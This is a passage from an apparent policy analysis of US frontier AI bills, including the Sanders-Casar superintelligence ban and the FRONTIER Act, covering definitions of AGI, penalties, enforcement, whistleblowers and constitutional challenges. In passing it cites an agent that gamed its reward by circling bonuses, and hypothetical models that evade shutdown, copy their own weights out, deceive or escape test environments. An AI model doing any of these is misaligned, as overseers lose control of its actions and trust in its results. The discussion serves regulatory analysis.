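A department that grants charters, approves models, disables systems and helps to dissolve companies would have great power over a major industry. It could favor a friendly company or destroy one that criticized it. Sanders answers that a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" now make these decisions, and that the public should make them instead. The bill also provides for a purely advisory board of scientific experts.

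Aguirre's remote governor raises the same concern, because whoever controls the permissions could cut off computing for a university or a rival country. He proposes that the chips report to both their owner and the international agency, which would make abuse easier to notice but would not prevent it. Requiring two independent bodies to agree before a cluster loses its permission would protect users better.

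Governments might also want superintelligence for themselves. The sponsors' summary states that "no person or entity" may develop it, but American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government. If Congress wants the ban to bind the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, the bill should name them.

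## Must a law define AGI before it can guard against it?

The EU AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not depend on a definition of AGI. A company that trains a model above California's compute threshold must report certain incidents whether or not anyone thinks the model is as intelligent as a person. However, a court could not enforce the Sanders and Casar bill's permanent ban on superintelligence without deciding what superintelligence is.

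### Definitions in three federal bills

S. 2604, a Senate defense bill, would have a committee of Pentagon officials study AI's progress toward AGI. According to the bill-summary website Congress Docket, the bill defines AGI as AI systems "potentially matching or exceeding human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". A loose definition is enough for a study, because the committee's members can disagree about what counts as AGI and still write a useful report.

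According to Congress Docket, S. 2938, the testing bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, defines superintelligence by long-term autonomous operation, superhuman cognitive performance across domains, and the potential for a system to modify itself to circumvent human control. But the bill's duties apply to developers of "advanced" systems, which it defines by compute, so a company could not avoid testing by denying that its model was superintelligent.

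Sanders and Casar rely much more heavily on their definition, and they have worded it in several ways. Their September 3 press statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". They set a lower threshold in the summary they published the same day, then raised it again in their September 23 release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times and Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* each paraphrased the introduced bill a little differently.

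| Description | Comparison with people | Breadth | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement, September 3 | "Surpass" | Not specified | Capacity to overthrow human governments |
| Sponsors' summary, September 3 | "Match or exceed", or easily modified to do so | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Able to plan and execute humanity's disempowerment, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government |
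| Sponsors' release, September 23 | "Exceeds" | "Most domains" | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
| Associated Press, September 23 | Exceeds | Not specified | Able to plan and execute humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| Scripps News, September 23 | Exceeds | "Most tasks" | Capable of planning humanity's destruction or disempowerment |

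Undermining a government is much easier than overthrowing one, and a system might manage it by running an effective disinformation campaign. The word "execute" is just as important, because any chatbot without safeguards can write a plan to destroy humanity, though probably a useless one. A ban on every system that can write such a plan would therefore cover almost all of them. A court would apply the bill's text, not a journalist's paraphrase, but the sponsors' two versions differ enough to change which models are legal.

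### Fair notice and a category officials can apply

The best argument for requiring a definition is that people can't obey a criminal law if they can't tell what it forbids. American courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness, partly because a vague law lets prosecutors choose whom to charge.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from LawAI, gives the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as an example. This federal anti-hacking law makes it a crime to obtain information by using a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Read literally, it covers anyone who breaks a website's terms by sharing a password with a partner, or breaks company policy by checking social media at work, so hundreds of millions of Americans would be committing crimes every week. Courts eventually narrowed the terms, but only after prosecutors had charged several people under the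 broad reading. One federal appeals court warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

An engineer might be in a similar position under a ban on superintelligence. The bill's recklessness requirement would protect someone who had no reason to suspect what a model could do. It would probably not protect an engineer who knew what her model could do but did not know whether that legally counted as superintelligence, because recklessness usually concerns the facts and misunderstanding the law is seldom a defense.

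Vague definitions cause problems even in laws that carry no prison sentence. Bullock and colleagues point out that officials cannot enforce a rule, and companies cannot comply with it, without some way to determine which products it covers. When coverage is unclear, cautious companies will spend money following rules that do not apply to them, while other companies will break rules that they should have followed.

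A federal energy law covered "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term included motors of up to three horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won, but it took litigation to settle the meaning of an ordinary word, even though anyone can measure a motor's power. There is no unit like horsepower for cognitive performance across most domains.

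### Definitions that depend on the outcome

Some proposals to ban AGI define it as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025) argues that such a rule cannot apply until the damage is done, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

This is too strong as a matter of logic, because a ban on AI that *could cause* extinction might apply before any AI had done so. The law already punishes drunk drivers for the danger they create, even if they hit no one. But the danger from an AI would be harder to prove. Police can measure the alcohol in a driver's blood, and they know from many thousands of crashes what the measurement means. No one can run a comparable test for the risk of extinction, so a developer could deny the danger until the catastrophe happened. In practice, a ban that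 relied on this definition alone might therefore fail in the way Hernandez describes.

The second half of the Sanders and Casar definition has the same weakness. It covers systems with "sufficient capabilities" to disempower humanity, but evaluators can't safely test for that in full. They would have to test for lesser abilities, such as evading shutdown, and argue about whether those abilities together are sufficient.

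Hernandez would therefore ban the lesser abilities directly. She notes that other laws already regulate dangerous conditions before anyone is hurt. European data protection law, for example, lets regulators fine a company for inadequate security even if no breach has occurred. She gives autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception as examples of what an AI law could prohibit.

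Her main model is nuclear arms control, with numerical limits such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and delivery systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The comparison supports her less than it seems to, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 prohibits most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons without defining a nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium figures to plan its inspections, and the missile figures come from a separate arrangement on exports. Governments agreed on a broad prohibition, and specialists worked out much of the measurement outside the treaty.

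Deception also has no natural unit of measurement, unlike plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. The precursor traits in the Sanders and Casar bill are close to what Hernandez wants, but the ability to "deceive humans" can't serve as a threshold until somebody specifies how often, in which tests and with what consequences. A usable provision might prohibit any system that copies its own weights to an outside server in more than 2 of 100 standardized trials. That limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but a developer could check whether a system exceeded it before release.

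### Laws that never mention AGI

Legislators can avoid defining AGI by attaching duties to something easier to identify. The enacted frontier laws use compute, company size, observed behavior or risk. If an agent breaks out of its test environment and injures somebody, California officials can ask for a report without first deciding how intelligent the agent is. People can lose control of a system that is worse than humans at most things, so limiting such a rule to AGI would sometimes weaken it.

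A law could regulate what officials do not yet understand, though no American frontier law has tried this. Bullock and colleagues call this an "epistemic" element of a definition and compare it to the Toxic Substances Control Act. Under that law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. A chemical that is not on the list counts as new, and a company must meet extra requirements before manufacturing it.

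A similar AI law might cover any model that performed far better than those regulators had already studied, and release models from the stricter duties as regulators came to understand them. Its scope would move with the frontier without requiring anyone to define human intelligence. Someone would still have to decide when a model was understood well enough to be released, which is harder than checking whether a chemical is on a list. A regulator with few staff might keep ordinary models under strict rules for years.

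Law relies on terms that nobody has defined precisely. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, and juries decide what that required in each case. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the LessWrong writer TsviBT asks why fuzzy definitions of AGI should be a problem when "the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time", a line Hernandez quotes.

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. The rule produces some errors, because a careful driver may be safe at 60 and a tired one dangerous at 40. The LawAI article, drawing on the philosopher Frederick Schauer, explains that legislators often accept these errors because a rule is much easier to follow and enforce consistently.

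A rule takes a lot of work to write well but little work to apply, so it suits speeding, where police deal with millions of drivers. Frontier AI involves perhaps ten companies, so officials could examine each important model individually. That is a reason to rely more on standards here than in traffic law.

Legal standards work best when most cases are easy. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a toy car is debatable and falls in what Hart called the "penumbra" of the word. The rule is workable if most visitors arrive in cars or on foot. With AGI, the hard cases matter most, because the leading companies are trying to build the very systems that people disagree about.

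### Can courts fix their mistakes?

Hernandez replies to TsviBT that society can survive a court's mistakes in ordinary cases. If a jury wrongly decides that a killing was manslaughter and not murder, the result may be tragic, but an appeals court may correct the error, whereas there may be no appeal after a catastrophe. She also expects companies to exploit a vague ban, as multinationals avoid tax by staying just inside the law, and she writes that the world can't risk a ban that companies have "80% avoided".

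Her point about irreversible mistakes is right, but it is mainly an argument against deciding too late. If a regulator must approve a model before training or release, and courts keep the model on hold during an appeal, a judge can still correct a wrongful refusal. A wrongful approval may be irreversible whether the law uses a rule or a standard, and a precise threshold set at the wrong level would not prevent it.

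The tax example also partly supports the other side. Tax codes are full of precise rules, and advisers get around them because they can see what each one covers. Because precise rules were not enough, the United Kingdom added a standard, the general anti-abuse rule, which lets the authorities cancel the tax advantages of an arrangement that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. An AI law could similarly combine specific limits with a broader prohibition on arranging development to evade them.

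Hernandez wrote before the Sanders and Casar bill and assumed that an AGI ban would probably resemble European product safety law, with fines that companies could treat as a business cost. Prison and forced dissolution would be much harder to treat that way. They also strengthen her case for precision, though for a different reason, because surprising someone with a penalty is more unfair when the penalty is harsher.

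### Letting somebody decide case by case

A law can combine a broad standard with fair notice by letting an official body designate particular models. The European Commission can already do this for models below the EU's compute threshold. Bullock and colleagues note that the Commission may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. After a designation, the developer knows that the rules apply to its model, even if nobody could have predicted the decision from the statute alone.

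American criminal law uses a similar method for drugs. The attorney general can temporarily ban a newly invented drug by publishing an order, which makes selling it a crime. Chemists can invent drugs faster than Congress can amend statutes, and developers can likewise train new models faster than Congress can amend them.

Designation suits duties such as audits and incident reports, which can begin after a system is designated. It suits a ban on superintelligence less well, because officials normally can't examine a system until a company has built it, which is what the ban is meant to prevent. To support such a ban, the power to designate would have to cover planned systems as well.

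### Rules that miss their purpose

Any definition legislators choose will be a proxy for something else they care about. The LawAI article uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where such a proxy fails and the rule no longer serves its purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning. The agent learned to score more by repeatedly circling through the same bonuses, and it never finished the race.

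Governments have made similar mistakes. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a circuit. The weapon complied with the treaty because an object is not in orbit until it has completed a circuit. It could also have evaded American early warning radar. The two countries agreed on better wording in 1979.

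A proxy can also defeat a law entirely. In 1992, Congress required makers of digital recording equipment to pay royalties, expecting digital tape to become the standard way of copying music. The law's definition of a digital music recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover the player because it copied files from a hard drive, while recognizing that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

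Compute thresholds are the most familiar proxies in AI law, but "exceeds human performance across most domains" is also a proxy. The sponsors mainly fear machines humans cannot control, and a system could escape control without being better than people at most things. A model that surpassed every human expert at hacking, persuasion and AI research but could not draw, compose music or understand speech might fall short in most domains and still be extremely dangerous. A developer could even leave out abilities like drawing or composing on purpose.

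A definition based on general ability could also cover a harmless system, such as one that surpasses most people across a long list of academic subjects yet reliably obeys its operators. The second half of the Sanders and Casar definition helps cover dangerous specialized systems, but it does not exclude systems like this one.

The LawAI article recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and stating a law's purpose in its text. If the bill said it aimed to prevent systems that people could not reliably control, a court could use that purpose to decide whether the bill covered a model that could hack but not draw.

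### Do released models already qualify?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and the model's test results were striking. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts AI systems into unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves them to work out the rules. People can solve all of the environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported a score of 62.7 percent with its standard harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test. With a second harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model remembers, the score was 99.9 percent. The foundation added that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The model also scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

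Other evidence from the same month conflicts with this. OpenAI announced that its systems could do the work of a research intern on well-defined tasks, but Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

Astra probably qualifies as superintelligence under the September 3 summary. A system only has to "match" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, which need not be most of them. Mathematics, programming, reading, translation and general knowledge would seem to be a broad enough range. Astra's weakness at long projects would matter little, because the summary does not require a system to match people at everything. Several older models might also qualify.

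The clause on modification makes that result more likely. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 37 percentage points with a new harness and the same model. If the lower score left doubt that the system matched people at learning unfamiliar tasks, a prosecutor could argue that somebody could "easily" modify it to reach the higher one. Executive Order 14110 used almost the same phrase, but only to decide which companies had to report to the government. The phrase is riskier in a ban, because a developer would have to anticipate every improvement an outsider could easily make.

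The September 23 wording is harder to apply. "Exceeds" rules out a tie, so even the 99.9 percent would prove little, because a test in which people can solve every environment can show that a system has matched them but not that it has surpassed them. "Most domains" also requires a list of domains and a comparison group of people, and the sponsors' release provides neither.

Whether a system counts as superintelligent can depend on which people the law compares it with. Suppose an agency tests a system in 20 domains, and the system outperforms the average adult in 16, a trained professional in 9, and the best living person in 3 (these figures are invented). If the law requires it to outperform people in "most" domains, it must do so in at least 11. The system is then superintelligent if the law compares it with the average adult, but not if the law compares it with professionals or the best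 living person.

The list of domains matters almost as much. A system that exceeds professionals in 5 of 10 domains does not exceed them in most. If the agency splits one of those 5, mathematics, into algebra, geometry and statistics, the same system exceeds professionals in 7 of 12 domains, or 58 percent, and becomes illegal.

"Exceeds" also sets no margin, so a system that did only slightly better than people in most domains would satisfy the sponsors' words.

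Commentators disagree about whether the bill covers existing models. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, argues that no model on the market comes close to meeting the main definition, because the best ones still fail tasks that a competent intern can do. This is not conclusive, because a system can fail some of those tasks and still do better than people in most domains. *Reason*'s claim that the bill would outlaw current models rests mainly on the precursor traits, so Ganglani could be right about the main definition and *Reason* about the bill as a whole. According to Scripps News, Casar told reporters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but neither version of the definition guarantees this, and the precursor traits make it even less certain.

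President Trump directed his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, Common Dreams reported. This would not affect a statute that defines its terms, because courts apply the statute's own definition. But if a law restricted "super intelligence" without defining it, a judge might be unsure whether Congress meant only AI that surpasses humans or any AI, including spam filters.

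### A definition that produces a score

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, offers a more measurable alternative, defining AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws on a psychological theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total score. They include mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60 percent. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

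This solves two of the problems with the Sanders and Casar wording by specifying which people AI is compared with and fixing the list of domains. An official could no longer change the result by counting algebra and geometry as separate domains. The equal weights are a choice, but a legislature could adopt them openly, as it does a speed limit.

The score would still be a poor trigger for a ban, because an average doesn't show whether a model has the particular abilities that make it dangerous. Suppose a model earns full marks on nine abilities and none on long-term memory, for a total of 90 percent. If the law applied at 95 percent, the developer could keep the model legal by never giving it a lasting memory, even if the model was very good at designing viruses. If the law applied at 60 percent, it could cover models that posed little danger.

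The definition's scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. A system ten times better than a person at mathematics gets the same 10 percent as one that is equally good, so the score can't be used to distinguish AGI from superintelligence. A law against systems that "match" people could use this definition, but a law against systems that "exceed" them would need a scale that goes higher.

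Legislators could use the score as an early warning instead. They could require large developers to publish it for every new model and presume that any model scoring above 80 percent needs closer examination unless the developer shows otherwise. A mistake would then lead to an unnecessary review rather than a prison sentence.

### Which provisions need the definition

A law can require companies to publish a safety framework, undergo an audit or secure a model's weights without defining AGI. These duties are useful even for models well below human level, and a company that has to comply unnecessarily loses only time and money. Compute and spending thresholds are good enough triggers, provided someone can update them.

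Incident-reporting rules should precisely describe the events that must be reported. A trigger such as "the model gained access to a computer whose owner had not agreed to take part in the test" is easier to apply than any definition of intelligence, and it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

Emergency orders should not depend on the definition either. If a model is helping someone release a pathogen, the secretary should not have to prove that its memory also matches a well-educated adult's. An AGI requirement would give the developer another ground for delay during an emergency.

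A waiting period before a model helps to build its successor requires comparing two models, which is simpler than comparing a model with humanity. A law can also define a temporary pause by compute, as the Sanders and Casar bill does.

Licensing falls in between. A compute threshold can determine who has to apply, but the regulator also needs a ground for refusal. "Unacceptable risk of losing control" would be a better ground than "superintelligence" because it refers to the danger. The term would still be vague, but an applicant who disagreed with a refusal could appeal before training the model, and nobody would be punished for guessing wrong about what the term meant.

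Only a permanent ban on superintelligence by name needs a definition. The compute caps from Aguirre and MIRI avoid one, but they would also ban many systems that are not superintelligent. If Congress prefers to ban superintelligence itself, it should at least specify which people the system is to be compared with, have the new department publish a list of domains and tests, and either delete the phrase about easy modification or limit it to changes the developer could reasonably foresee.

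Congress could then attach the prison sentences to conduct that people can recognize. The Sanders and Casar bill would require a charter and federal approval, so it could make it a crime to knowingly train an advanced system without permission, or to keep running one after an order to stop. An engineer knows whether her company has a permit, even if no one can tell her whether the system will be superintelligent. The department would use the definition to decide when to refuse a permit, and a court could review a disputed refusal before the system was built.

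## What happens when a developer breaks the rules, and will the rules survive in court?

A permit rule enforced with prison sentences would be unusual among frontier AI laws. California, New York and Illinois rely on monetary civil penalties, and most of the maximums are small for the largest developers.

### What a violation costs

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and a court can order a developer to pay up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the original version allowed.

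Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission can also fine a developer that gives it misleading information or refuses to let it evaluate a model.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years, half the maximum in the Sanders and Casar bill. The AI Kill Switch Act would set daily penalties of $2 million and $20 million.

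Suppose a developer has $30 billion in annual revenue, or about $82 million a day.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.003 percent |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.01 percent |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 100 days | $100 million | 0.3 percent |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $900 million | 3 percent |
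| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 100 days | $1 billion | 3.3 percent |
| AI Kill Switch Act, higher rate for 100 days | $2 billion | 6.7 percent |

The company would take in California's maximum penalty in about 18 minutes. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry it more.

Even a fine of $10 million a day may be too small to deter a company. If the model it was ordered to stop brought in half the company's revenue, keeping the model running would earn $41 million a day. Deterrence would therefore depend largely on the prison term and the court's power to order compliance, which the bill makes easier to use by dropping the usual requirement to prove irreparable harm. Congress could also set the fine at $10 million a day or everything the model earned while the order was in force, whichever was higher.

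The FRONTIER Act's penalties overlap for one duty and may be missing for another. A large developer that operates a frontier model without filing its yearly disclosure statement would owe $10,000 a day, but the general penalty of $1 million a day also covers the disclosure section, and the bill does not specify which applies. Section 5's list of duties that carry fines omits the duty to keep unredacted assessment reports for five years, so a developer that destroyed them might pay nothing under that section.

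The bill's ban on knowingly false statements is also too narrow because it covers only the reports that accompany new models. Another federal law already makes it a crime to lie to the government, which would cover false incident reports. But unlike SB 53, neither law clearly covers a company that lies to the public about whether it is following its safety framework.

State attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports could sue under the FRONTIER Act. This matters if the federal government is reluctant to act, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would suspend the state's case. If the Justice Department then settled for a token amount in a binding judgment, the state could not resume its case. The bill should let states object to a settlement before a judge approves it.

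### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 in the law's first 11 months. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general has not announced a case, but if he brought one, the court would have to interpret OpenAI's own wording.

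The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent requests for information that month. It uses such requests to gather evidence, and they do not imply that a company broke the law. No fine appears to have followed by early December, but that is little evidence of leniency, because fines can take years. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later.

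### Who would do the work

The FRONTIER Act would give most of the federal work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Within 180 days, this official would have to write rules on safety frameworks, verifiers and modifications to models, and set up two confidential reporting systems.

The deadline is probably unrealistic, because the under secretary must publish proposed rules and consider comments on them. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites agency estimates that a rule takes from six months to more than four years, with an average of a year and a half at the Department of Transportation. At that average, if the bill were enacted on April 1, 2027, the rules would be ready in about October 2028, a year late. Congress could authorize interim rules that take effect before the comments arrive.

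The under secretary would also have no dedicated budget. The bill lets the office charge large developers the cost of running the registry, but not of reviewing incidents or licensing verifiers. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded it, offered more funding. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, plus fees from verifiers and large developers. CAISI could also have paid technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows. If each employee cost $400,000 a year, including overhead, $100 million would pay for 250 people.

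A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, might supply some of that expertise. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for it. The bill's June text (House Science Committee, 2026) would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department, but under a different under secretary. If Congress passed both measures without connecting them, the technical staff and the legal duties could end up in separate offices.

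Even with more money, the office could not investigate much, because the FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary no power to issue subpoenas or inspect a company's premises. The under secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer, but for smaller developers would mostly depend on what they and their auditors chose to report. The Justice Department could demand documents once it had sued, but it would first need enough evidence to sue. A subpoena power limited to suspected violations and reported incidents would close this gap.

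### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees often know about a violation before a regulator does. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and tell the employee who made a report each month what they are doing about it.

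California's AI whistleblower protection covers only people whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who noticed that the company had fabricated an audit would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

The Great American AI Act would have protected all employees and independent contractors of AI companies. A worker who won a retaliation case could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay with interest, plus damages and legal costs. An engineer on $400,000 a year who won after 18 months would receive $1.2 million for lost pay alone. But the draft's summary mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law. An engineer who reported a dangerous model that broke no such law might not have been protected, though California law would protect her if the danger was serious enough.

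The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection. An employee could report an incident through the confidential system, which is open to the public, but the company could fire her if it found out. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore reports from anyone else. The sponsors should restore the June draft's remedies for whistleblowers, extend them to reports of serious danger, and require the under secretary to review reports from employees.

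### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, but the limits are looser for commercial information. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can usually require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its products if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

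Developers would point to two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked provisions that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material. A developer could similarly argue that SB 53 forces it to express opinions about a controversial subject, the danger of AI.

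The comparison is imperfect because those laws drew companies into judging other people's lawful speech. A test of whether a model can break into a power station concerns a physical danger, and its result is a fact about the company's product. But "catastrophic risk" is partly a forecast, so it is not certain how a court would rule.

Legislators can reduce the risk by asking what a company did instead of what it believes. Requiring a developer to list the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it applied is safer than requiring it to explain whether its model endangers humanity. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act mostly take the safer approach. The federal bill's good-faith exception also helps, because it would protect developers from penalties for reasonable statements that turned out to be wrong.

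Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable because it would make a developer publish its verifier's findings on its website. If the verifier judged that a model's risks outweighed its benefits, the developer would have to publish an opinion it might strongly reject. In 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that made companies announce on their websites that their products had not been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that finance war in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The simplest solution is for the under secretary to publish the findings instead.

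### Vagueness

Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones, so most of these laws are less likely to be struck down for vagueness than a ban on superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act's prison term is fairly safe because it applies to people who willfully disobey an order, which must describe the restrictions.

The bill is weaker on "loss of control", which it does not define even though a developer that failed to report it could owe $1 million a day. A company whose agent ignored an instruction while running overnight might reasonably wonder whether that was a loss of control. A short definition with examples would help, as would a procedure for asking the under secretary in advance.

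### How much an agency can decide

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court accepted that Congress can expressly authorize an agency to define a term or fill in the details of a law. Van Arsdale and Frazier give the example of pesticide law, which lets the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declare an organism a "pest".

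Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal.

The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary set "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks. Suppose the under secretary used that power to require every framework to prohibit the release of any model that scored above a certain level on a biology test. A developer would argue that the power to prescribe what a framework contains does not clearly include the power to keep a multibillion-dollar product off the market, and it might well win. If Congress wants the under secretary to set test scores that determine whether a model can be released, it should write that into the bill.

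The June 2026 letter that took Anthropic's models offline would have been harder to defend on this ground, because the government used an export law to remove a product from the domestic market. But courts tend to defer more to the executive on national security, and Anthropic restored the models before any court ruled.

A law can also be struck down if Congress delegates power to an agency without an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Courts rarely find that a law fails this test, but some commentators expect the Supreme Court to make it stricter, according to Van Arsdale and Frazier. The AI Kill Switch Act's broad power to redefine the companies it covers is easier to challenge on this ground than the FRONTIER Act's power to change its thresholds, which is guided by fairly specific criteria.

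The under secretary's appointment could also be challenged in court. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, which the Constitution allows only for "inferior officers". In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by the commerce secretary had too much power for inferior officers, because no superior within the executive branch could review their decisions. The FRONTIER Act does not explicitly allow the secretary to overrule the under secretary on licenses or rules. A court might infer this power, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill that grants it.

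### Due process for emergency orders

The Constitution generally requires notice and a hearing before the government takes someone's property, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterward. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let regulators suspend an indicted bank official immediately and take up to 90 days to hold a hearing and decide. The FRONTIER Act requires a decision within 30 days of the developer's request, so its timetable looks defensible.

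However, a grand jury had already charged the bank official, which gave some independent assurance that the suspension was justified. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary who issued the order could also decide the challenge to it. The bill preserves claims that the section is unconstitutional, but that may not help a company whose only objection is that the secretary used it in bad faith.

Criminal penalties make the problem worse. If the secretary issued a provisional order and never made it final, an executive could face prison for violating an order that no court had power to review. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that when an administrative decision plays a critical part in a criminal conviction, some meaningful review of it must be available. Congress could avoid this problem by allowing a prison term only after a judge has reviewed the order.

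### What a federal law would displace

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. According to the sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

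The text does not clearly do what the summary describes. If "new" obligations are those that states create after the federal law passes, all three statutes would survive, because they already exist. If they are obligations beyond those in the federal law, any state duty that matched a federal one would survive. The sponsors probably meant neither, and deleting "new" would make their intention clear.

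If the clause overrides existing laws, California and New York would lose their rules on publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, and Illinois would lose its audits as well. California might argue that it could still make developers follow their frameworks, since following a framework is different from disclosing it. California's register of AI auditors would probably survive because it regulates auditors, not developers. Some of SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, though a right to report violations would be of little use if the state could no longer enforce the duties being violated.

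The bill expressly leaves states free to enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases of AI. Section 9 might also let states prohibit the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as the original RAISE Act did, because such a law would require no disclosure, audit or report. The bill might therefore permit a ban on release while forbidding a much milder requirement to publish a safety plan.

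The June draft's preemption was broader but would have lasted only three years. It would have overridden any state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. Roll Call (2026) reported that this included AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave AB 2013 in force, because that law is not about catastrophic risk, but the Act's preemption has no expiry date.

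Section 9 would also take effect too early. The bill gives it no separate start date, so if the bill became law on April 1, 2027, the state rules would presumably lapse that day, but developers would not have to publish a federal safety framework until April 2028. Preemption in each area should begin only when the corresponding federal duty takes effect.

A partial defeat in court could make that gap permanent. When judges strike down one part of a statute, they usually try to keep the rest. If they decided that the disclosure duties violated the First Amendment, the ban on state disclosure laws might remain. An ordinary severability clause, in which Congress asks courts to preserve whatever they can, would make this more likely. Congress should instead provide that if a court strikes down a federal duty, the corresponding part of section 9 is void too.

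### One national rule or many

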